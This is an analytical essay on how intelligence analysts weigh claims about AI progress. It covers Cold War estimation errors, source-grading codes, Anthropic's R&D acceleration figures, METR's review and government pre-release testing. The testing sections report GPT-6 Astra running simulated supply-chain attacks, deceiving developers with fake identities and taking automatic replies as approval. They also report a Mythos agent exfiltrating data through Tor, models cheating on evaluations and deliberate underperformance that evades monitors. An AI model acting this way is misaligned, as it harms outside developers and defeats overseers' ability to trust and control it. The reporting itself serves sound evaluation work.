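Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." Historians disagree about how badly Moscow overreacted. Podvig thinks the programmes put no measurable strain on the Soviet economy, since few were new and most never got beyond paper. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, finds a deeper and longer-lasting fear. Soviet leaders worried that lasers in orbit could strike ground targets almost instantly, and they kept opposing SDI until 1989. The Soviets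 also tested their own X-ray laser in late 1987.

The most serious harm may have been diplomatic. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in its offensive weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit missile defence. Westwick thinks that if the Americans had better understood Soviet fears, the result might have been radical reductions in nuclear arms. But Soviet leaders had objected to missile defence before anyone promoted the X-ray laser, so more modest claims from Teller would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

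### How the errors ended

In each case somebody objected early and was more or less right.

| Claim | Who stood to gain | Early objection | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear bomber, 1958 | Contractors and supporters of the American one | Eisenhower, after nine days | Later intelligence about Bounder | Unclear |
| Missile gap, 1957 | US Air Force | Army, August 1960 | Photographs, intercepts and spies | Nearly 4 years |
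| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Its Japanese sponsors and AI researchers abroad | McCarthy, 1983 | The project's end | 10 years |
| X-ray laser, 1983 | Livermore laboratory | Woodruff, within days | Corrected tests and slow progress | About 5 years |

Arguments alone rarely settled these disputes. The Army's objection in 1960 did not persuade the CIA or the Air Force, and the doubts of Velikhov's commission did not stop the Soviet ministries from winning approval for their programme in 1985. Eisenhower did better because he could speak with the authority of the intelligence agencies, but the funding continued. Satellite photographs helped to lower every agency's launcher estimate in little more than a year. Even the Air Force, which still dissented, cut its estimate from 200 to about 50. The photographs helped because the dispute was over how many launchers existed. Photographs could not have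 shown that Japan's computers or Teller's laser would fail, so officials had to wait to find out.

Foreign analysts can test a released AI model much as they could count launchers, and far sooner. Forecasts of AGI are more like the claims about Super-Excalibur, which existed only in theory and depended on future funding.

The people who repeated each claim mattered as much as those who made it. Soviet ministries had no reason to help Teller, but his optimism supported their own requests for money. Chávez and the American engine builders could use the Soviet bomber in the same way, and American AI researchers could use Japan's plan. A government that wants to know whether it is overreacting to a rival's hype might first look at which of its own departments and companies are repeating it. Some now do so when they lobby over China.

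The four errors led mainly to spending, and none led to an attack. Only the missile gap overestimate clearly contributed to a large build-up of deployed weapons.

### The mistakes that nobody remembers

These cases make hype look like the usual problem because scares that came to nothing make good stories. Historians could also list real advances that intelligence agencies missed. David (2020) observes in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* that the United States missed practically every important Soviet missile and space breakthrough of the 1950s, including the first intercontinental missile tests and the Sputnik launches. An agency that had learned only from the missile gap would discount a rival's announcements, which would have been a mistake in 1957.

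Successful estimates get almost no attention. The same September 1961 document that ended the belief in a missile gap also reviewed Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe. The agencies' earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers had been about right, and the new evidence did not change it. They had tracked this secret programme with reasonable accuracy during the worst overestimate of the Cold War.

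Declassification further distorts the sample. Much of the record on early American monitoring of Soviet missiles is still secret, and the sources on the X-ray laser exist largely because Woodruff filed a grievance and a congressman asked questions. If Woodruff had kept quiet, historians might have Teller's letters but no record that anyone at Livermore disagreed with them.

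## How analysts rate and discount a company's claim

The analysts who argued over Soviet missiles in 1960 had to decide how much weight to give thin evidence. Analysts of foreign AI face the same problem but have written rules to help them, though these weren't designed with AI companies in mind. Two ODNI directives govern how American analysts describe their sources and express uncertainty, and NATO members share an older code for grading reports.

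### What the American directives require

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts at every American intelligence agency to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. They can mention factors such as a source's access to the information, motivation, expertise, possible bias and possible deception. They must also separate what a source reported from their own assumptions and conclusions, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, identify future observations, called indicators, that would change their judgement.

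The directive assigns a range of probabilities to each word analysts may use for likelihood. "Likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence levels separately describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 90% forecast that rests on one press release. To prevent confusion, analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

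Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original usable source, so an estimate should normally cite a company's blog post rather than a newspaper's summary of it. For secret reports, analysts take the description of the source from the report itself, but for public information they may write their own description. ODNI also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones corroborate each other. An analyst who wrote one for the articles about DeepSeek's V4 would have to work out how many came from the same release.

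Analysts must keep a copy of any internet source for at least a year. This is useful for checking AI companies' claims because the companies edit their announcements, as OpenAI did with Astra's scores. In a crisis, an agency may send out an assessment without full sourcing, but it must reissue the assessment with that sourcing within 30 days. Finance officials reacted to Claude Mythos in less than 15 days. Agencies also remove the sourcing from assessments before publishing them, which may be why the 2026 threat assessment cites nothing for its passage on AI.

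In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing publicly and commercially available information, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, ODNI's executive for open-source intelligence, called the standard the first of several necessary updates.

The directives list the factors that affect credibility but don't rank them. An analyst could truthfully write that a company "has direct access to the information and a financial interest in it". That sentence applies equally to the company's audited revenue and to its chief executive's prediction of AGI, so a policymaker can't tell from it which to believe.

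### The Admiralty Code

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty Code, which NATO later adopted. Under the code, an analyst gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
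| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The analyst is supposed to choose the letter and number separately, because an honest informant can pass on a false rumour (B5) and a habitual liar can report something several other people saw (E1).

The letter depends on the source's record, but an AI company's record can differ by type of claim. Anthropic's claims about Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws held up well, while Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code did not. A single letter for Anthropic would be too harsh on its statements about existing models or too generous to its forecasts. The analyst can avoid this by grading each kind of statement separately.

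The credibility number is hard to assign well when a claim concerns an unreleased model. Nobody outside the company can see the model, so a strict analyst would have to give the claim a 6, the same grade as an anonymous rumour. A hurried analyst might see ten articles about the claim and give it a 1.

Neither part of the code gives the analyst a likelihood ratio. Two claims might both be rated C3 even though one company would almost never make such a claim falsely and the other would do so routinely. To tell them apart, the analyst has to look at the circumstances in which each company made its claim.

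### Six questions about a claim

The analyst can start by asking who is speaking, to whom, and what the speaker stands to gain. A company raising money gains by making its model sound powerful, but the same company may prefer a modest description in a safety report, where a powerful model could oblige it to take expensive precautions. The analyst therefore has to consider the direction of the motive as well as its strength, because lowering the estimate would be wrong for the safety report.

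The next factor is legal liability, which is why Anthropic's prospectus deserves more trust than a remark on stage. Under American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material false statement in the registration document without proving intent to deceive. Investors who sue over an interview generally have to prove intent or recklessness. The warnings in a filing deserve less weight than its claims, because a company can be sued for leaving out a risk but rarely is for exaggerating one.

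The third question is whether outsiders can check the claim. They need defined terms and access to the model, or at least a date by which the evidence will appear. When the main claim fails this test, part of it may still pass. In April, for example, outsiders could check the few Mythos flaws that Anthropic had described in full.

If someone has checked the claim, the analyst should find out what evidence the reviewer saw and whether the reviewer has ever disagreed with the company. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Among other problems, a staff survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions. This criticism makes METR's later agreement with Anthropic on other points stronger evidence, because approval from a reviewer that approves everything would not change the probability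 that a claim is true.

The fifth question is whether the reports are independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) come from outlets in Utah and India, but both carry the same Associated Press story, so they count as one report.

Finally, the analyst asks what physical and commercial traces should exist if the claim is true.

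| Trace | Where outsiders can find it | What it can test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade records, suppliers' accounts | Whether the company could have trained a model of the claimed size | Companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them |
| Power | Satellite images, grid applications | When a data centre began running, and roughly how large it is | The same building may serve customers as well as researchers |
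| Spending | Company accounts, construction contracts | Whether the company expects growth | A company without the capability can spend as much |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, staff profiles | Which skills the company needs | Automation could reduce hiring or make each new researcher worth more |
| Revenue | Company accounts | Whether customers find the products useful | It reflects released models, not those still in the laboratory |
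| Products | Using them | What the released model can do | The company's best model may be months ahead |

These traces are most useful for claims about size. Suppose a company says it trained a model on 100,000 chips at one site. If each chip, with its share of networking and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If a search would find such a site 80% of the time when the claim is true, and something that looks like one 30% of the time when it is false, then finding nothing would lower an analyst's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to about 22%. Finding an apparent site would raise it to about 73%. Satellite images would be much less useful for checking a claim about how a company's researchers spend their day, because they would look much the same whether or not the claim was true.

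### Claude and Anthropic's research

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic used a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, "collaborates", Claude does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous.

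That month, Anthropic gave a different measure in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model. It estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This lower bound is short of a doubling but doesn't rule one out. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had written that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

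An analyst who applied the six questions to both September statements at the end of that month might have reached these answers:

| Question | Claude "leads" 26% of research | Progress has sped up at least 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | A high figure impresses investors before a share sale and supports Amodei's call for a slowdown | A low figure keeps Anthropic below its own safety threshold |
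| Is there legal liability? | Less than for a filing | Less than for a filing |
| Can outsiders check it? | No, because it depends on internal records | Partly, from the scores of released models |
| Who has published a check? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Are there independent reports? | No, the coverage came from Anthropic's post | No |
| What traces exist? | Revenue and coding use, which would exist anyway | A jump at Mythos, but otherwise no clear change in released models |
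| Admiralty grade | C3 | C2 |

Both statements get a C because Anthropic's record on its current models is good but METR had found the company's February risk report poorly supported. The estimate of pace gets a 2 because Anthropic reported a substantial speed-up despite having a reason to keep the estimate low. The same motive makes Anthropic's July denial that it had crossed the threshold less persuasive.

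The 26% figure gets a 3 mainly because of how Anthropic measured it. According to IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. One copy of Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, both copies would err in the same direction. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI-generated work is a risk and that no standard method exists.

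The rise from less than 1% is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, provided that any bias stayed the same. But the rise may be less dramatic than it sounds. Most of the work was already at the "collaborates" level or higher by August, and a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of those tasks into "leads".

The press coverage added no evidence and lost some of the detail. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) keeps the word "leads" in its title, but Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* opens by saying that Claude drives the work. IT之家 used 主导, which can mean "lead" or "dominate". Its article explains that people supervise, but an analyst in Beijing who saw only the headline could easily imagine a laboratory where AI was in charge.

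Commercial evidence doesn't help much in checking the 26% figure either. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from The Next Web, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounted for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. Customers evidently find Claude useful for writing code, but that would be true whether it led 26% of Anthropic's research or 5%.

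### From a share of the work to a speed

The two statements are compatible, because an AI can lead a quarter of the research without speeding it up enormously. Suppose Claude instantly did the tasks that take up 26% of the working time, and nobody had to supervise it. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the whole job would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. People would have to do the remaining work about 11% faster to bring the overall speedup to 1.5 times, and nearly 50% faster to bring it to 2 times.

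This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has found the same thing with code, because people now struggle to review everything Claude writes. A reader commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that if half of a researcher's time goes on non-coding work that can't be sped up, even instant coding can at most double the output.

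Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Almost two years later, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. An analyst who saw faster progress in 2026 would have to consider whether it also had a cause other than AI doing the research.

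Suppose an analyst starts with a 40% probability that Anthropic is improving its models at least 1.5 times as fast as it did a year earlier. If the company would publish a system card like this one with probability 0.7 if the hypothesis were true and 0.2 if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 3.5 and the estimate rises to 70%. If the probability of a claim like the 26% is 0.8 when the hypothesis is true and 0.5 when it is false, that ratio is 1.6. Applying both ratios would give 79%, which is too high because both statements come from one company and may rest on the same data. The wording of the estimate would be the same either way, since 70% and 79% both count as "likely" on ODNI's scale.

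At the end of September, an analyst could have defended this:

> Anthropic reports that its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. The company's own models produced that figure, and no outsider has published a check of it. We judge it likely that Anthropic is improving its models at least 1.5 times as fast as a year ago. Our confidence is low because the main evidence comes from the company. An outside review covering unreleased models could change this judgement.

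The passage takes several sentences because ODNI's rules require analysts to separate the report from the judgement and the likelihood from the confidence. The last sentence is the indicator. If the passage is too long for a summary, the judgement is the sentence to keep, with "low confidence" in a separate sentence beside it. Keeping the 26% instead would give the policymaker a precise number that doesn't measure speed.

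### What the outside review found

METR was already carrying out such a review and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to scores for unreleased models, computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions, which fits Anthropic's description of "leads".

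The September judgement therefore held up. An analyst could now write "very likely" with moderate confidence, and ODNI's rules would require a note explaining what had changed. METR didn't confirm the 26%, and its index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

METR also concluded, as quoted by KSL, that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An analyst who lowered every Anthropic figure out of habit would have made its estimate of acceleration less accurate.

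Other figures from inside Anthropic needed a steep discount. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. Halving every number would reduce the 12 to 6, still three times METR's central estimate for the company, and the system card's 1.5 to 0.75, which would mean that Anthropic had slowed down.

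### Where the procedure fails

Secrecy limits even a good outside check. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible, but a company with weak evidence could give it too. METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it, which is some reason to doubt that it was weak.

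A foreign analyst has no lawful way to see the missing pages. The commentator thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary, but no other country's legislature has that power over Anthropic. METR's assessment covers only one company. If a laboratory has invited nobody in, the analyst cannot answer the question "who has checked it?" For a secret military programme, the analyst cannot answer that question or most of the other five.

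Physical and commercial traces can also lag behind a real advance, and the faster pace at Anthropic would have been almost invisible from outside. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, so counting chips would have revealed nothing unusual. According to The Indian Express, the evidence included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had estimated the speed-up at 1.7, and METR's benchmark figure rose to 1.9 with newer unreleased models included. Someone looking only at released products could reasonably have argued that nothing had changed apart from the jump at Mythos.

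Well-informed outsiders also underestimated the pace. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. They knew the companies' claims, so at least some of the error probably came from discounting those claims too heavily. The error may also have come from a reasonable reading of the public evidence, since much of the change happened inside the laboratories.

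An agency can check whether it has this habit by recording each company claim it marks down, the discount it applied and what later proved true. Without such a record, analysts can easily forget the claims they wrongly dismissed, especially if the file contains only the grade "truth cannot be judged". That grade can never be wrong, but under ODNI's standards analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of error. In the earlier example, a government would start a crash programme if the estimate reached 20%, and it cannot tell from a grade of C6 whether the estimate is above or below that line.

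## Government testing of models before release

METR could check Anthropic's claims about its research because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. Government testers usually need a company's permission too. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test models before their public release, through what testers call pre-deployment access. With this access, officials can replace some of a company's claims with their own measurements.

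### How the testers get access

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together and share their access to them, according to AISI. That August, MeriTalk reports, Anthropic and OpenAI became the first companies to sign agreements with the American institute. The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

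Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether a model could write malware. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST says that one purpose is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which is also a purpose of an intelligence estimate. UK AISI has similar access and, as a trusted partner, can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

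Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finished the framework in early August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but still hadn't released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't see what a company accepts by joining, including whether the testers may publish what they find. NIST's announcement of the May agreements doesn't mention publication.

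Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to models that companies offer in the EU, so the Commission has much less power over a model that a company uses only internally.

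In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for an external auditor but has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

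OpenAI has since named its first assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get some of the same resources as the company's own researchers, such as source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

| Arrangement | Who tests | When | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, since 2024 | US government | Before and after release | Yes |
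| UK AISI partnerships | UK government | Before and after release | Yes |
| Executive order, June 2026 | US government | Up to 30 days before other partners get the model | Yes |
| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | European Commission or its experts | Mainly once the model is on the market | Only at the risk of a fine |
| OpenAI's assessors, November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | During development and after | Yes, and it chose them |

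### One test from handover to report

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests that outside testers can have little time even after a company agrees to testing. OpenAI first warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the unreleased model. It released Astra on 3 September, so outside testers probably had a few weeks at most with anything close to the final version. Apollo Research had three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

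UK AISI tested what Astra would do unprompted when a hacking exercise proved too hard. In earlier incidents, models had responded by attacking real open-source projects, so AISI simulated that situation. In the simulation, the exercise was difficult, previous attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by mistake. Other language models generated the responses to Astra's commands, so Astra could not reach a real network. AISI ran the test with the cyber classifiers off.

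In some runs Astra left the exercise and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people's systems depend on. It invented identities to deceive developers, made useful contributions to win their trust, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

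OpenAI published the first results in its system card on launch day. UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the report's figures. The table compares both sets of results with a "honeypot" test that OpenAI designed and described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). The test placed a poorly protected service next to the exercise and recorded whether the model attacked it.

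| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot | 0% | 56% | Not given |
| UK AISI, in OpenAI's system card | 12% (60 of 499 runs) | Not given | Not given |
| Same, with the internet explicitly out of bounds | 0.4% (2 of 500 runs) | Not given | Not given |
| UK AISI, in its own report | 29.2% | 6.3% | 0% |

The 12% and 29.2% rates probably come from different sets of runs, since AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card came out. An analyst who copied the 12% figure into an estimate on launch day would have needed to correct it within a month.

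OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of the honeypot result, but UK AISI's test ranked Astra below Sol. Both results may be accurate. OpenAI based its honeypot on the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it strengthened Astra's training afterward. Astra may therefore have learned to avoid that kind of trap without becoming as careful in other situations. The system card reported that Astra attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation but omitted that Sol did so less often.

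UK AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limit on its results. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it recognises as fake, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how it would behave on a real network. But in real incidents, other companies' models went out of bounds after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated, so a model's belief that nothing is real may offer little protection.

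The simulated attacks are also weak evidence of skill, because another language model decided whether each trick worked. An intelligence analyst estimating what Astra can do needs a test on a working network.

### How hard the testers try

A model's score on a pre-release test depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance. Testers choose how many attempts the model gets, how many tokens it may use and which tools it has. UK AISI's test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, shows how much these choices affect the score.

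Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the defences. The designers had planted a route for the attacker to find in AISI's earlier networks, but not in this one. Each model started without login details, and its goal was to take administrative control of the company's research systems.

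GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version that OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut one more short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

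The results depended heavily on the token limit. With a limit of 70 million tokens, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would have counted as failures. Its fastest run cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens if its price per token matched the median run's. AISI had stopped two older models at 10 million tokens in its April tests on an easier network. With that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored zero out of 12, and AISI could have accurately reported that the model failed every attempt.

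Some conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the model. Nobody was defending the network, the software lacked the latest security updates, and UK AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block. AISI disclosed all of this, and also said that larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide could have improved the results. The test may therefore have overstated the danger in some ways and understated it in others.

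Testers also have to read what the model did, because it may have passed by cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Conversely, according to OpenAI's card, Astra can deliberately underperform when told to, in ways that even monitors built to catch this miss.

Testing models under realistic conditions creates risks. UK AISI used to give models access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried a supply-chain attack on real people and organisations. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but less realistic.

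### When official findings differ from the claims

In the alignment test, UK AISI's finding was less favourable than the company's claim. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", the company's highest level. A model meets this level if it can develop attacks on many hardened real-world systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

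The first outside results were mixed. Irregular, a private security laboratory that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A sceptic in September could reasonably have called OpenAI's "Critical" rating an overclaim, although OpenAI had based it partly on tests by its own experts, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system.

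Zero Energy then tested something close to the second part of OpenAI's definition, because the network was hardened and the model was given only a goal. Astra's 11 successes support the company's claim, though there were no defenders. If the sceptic had written "probably hype" in September, the estimate would have needed revising in December.

In July, UK AISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro had hacking skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. That gap is within the three to six months that DeepSeek had given for V4, so a reader who doubled DeepSeek's figure to allow for boasting would have overestimated it. The comparison covers only hacking, and AISI warned that the result did not predict whether later Chinese models would match the bigger advances of 2026.

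The same month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. An analyst who inferred K3's hacking ability from its third place in Artificial Analysis's general ranking would therefore have overestimated it.

Government testers have also made mistakes, and two of the clearest underestimated progress. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test, and two did. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer. In December 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Two months later UK AISI estimated that it was doubling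 every 4.7 months. At the first rate task length almost triples in a year, and at the second it grows nearly sixfold. A foreign ministry that planned on the December figure would have expected AI to complete tasks about half as long after a year as the later estimate implies.

### Who sees the results

Pre-release testing corrects the host government's view of a model before anyone else's. TRT Haber, Turkey's state broadcaster, reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* ("OpenAI's new AI model passes Britain's most advanced cyber test in five hours") that the British prime minister had the Zero Energy findings before he gave a public statement on AI the day before publication. CAISI's staff can brief American agencies in classified settings, but most of what CAISI learns from pre-release testing concerns American models, while American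 intelligence estimates cover foreign ones. The most useful official tests for those estimates are of Chinese models with published weights, which governments can test without a company's permission.

A rival government has less access. OpenAI limits access to Astra in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions, and no Chinese tester can ask for a version with its safeguards off. Beijing therefore depends on its spies, published findings, and whatever access Chinese users can get.

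The US government now publishes fewer findings from its tests of AI models. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* ("US AI safety experts report to the White House"), an Associated Press story, says that CAISI suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI models and that in August Congress began asking why. By October the administration had renamed the centre CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" now in its title. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

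When a government publishes no test report on a model, foreign readers will find it hard to tell whether the model was untested or the result was alarming, embarrassing to a company or simply secret.

Foreign readers may also distrust published results. Chinese state media have already listed an American evaluation of DeepSeek's models as part of a campaign against China. Readers may have doubts about UK AISI too, though it might seem more neutral, because Britain is an American ally and the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Its parent department promotes it as "world-leading", so it has some interest in dramatic findings.

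That suspicion makes a test much less informative. In the worked example of capability X, a pass on an outsider's test raised an estimate from 10% to 67%. If a Chinese analyst thinks there is one chance in five that the testers would announce a pass whatever the model did, the same announcement raises the estimate only to about 30%. An analyst in London, who can telephone the testers, would still be near 67%, so publishing the result would leave the two governments' estimates further apart than before the test.

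### Confirmation can raise alarm

The British government presented its December 2025 report as replacing speculation with evidence. Officials often hope that independent evidence will calm a debate, but it does so only if the truth is less frightening than the claims.

Peter Haigh, a senior technology official at the NCSC, called the Zero Energy results a significant step up in capability. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

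Press coverage was less careful, much as it is with company claims. Engadget and TRT Haber both put five hours in their headlines, the time of the fastest of 12 runs and about a third of the median. TRT Haber also gave the cost as $50 rather than the median of $168. The story appeared while an AI-assisted attack was still keeping millions of people in Britain from using online benefits services, though nothing linked OpenAI's models to it. A foreign official reading a summary that week would have had trouble telling the test from the attack.

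OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about what criminals can do with the product, but it would not reassure a rival government, which would worry that American agencies could use the model without those safeguards.

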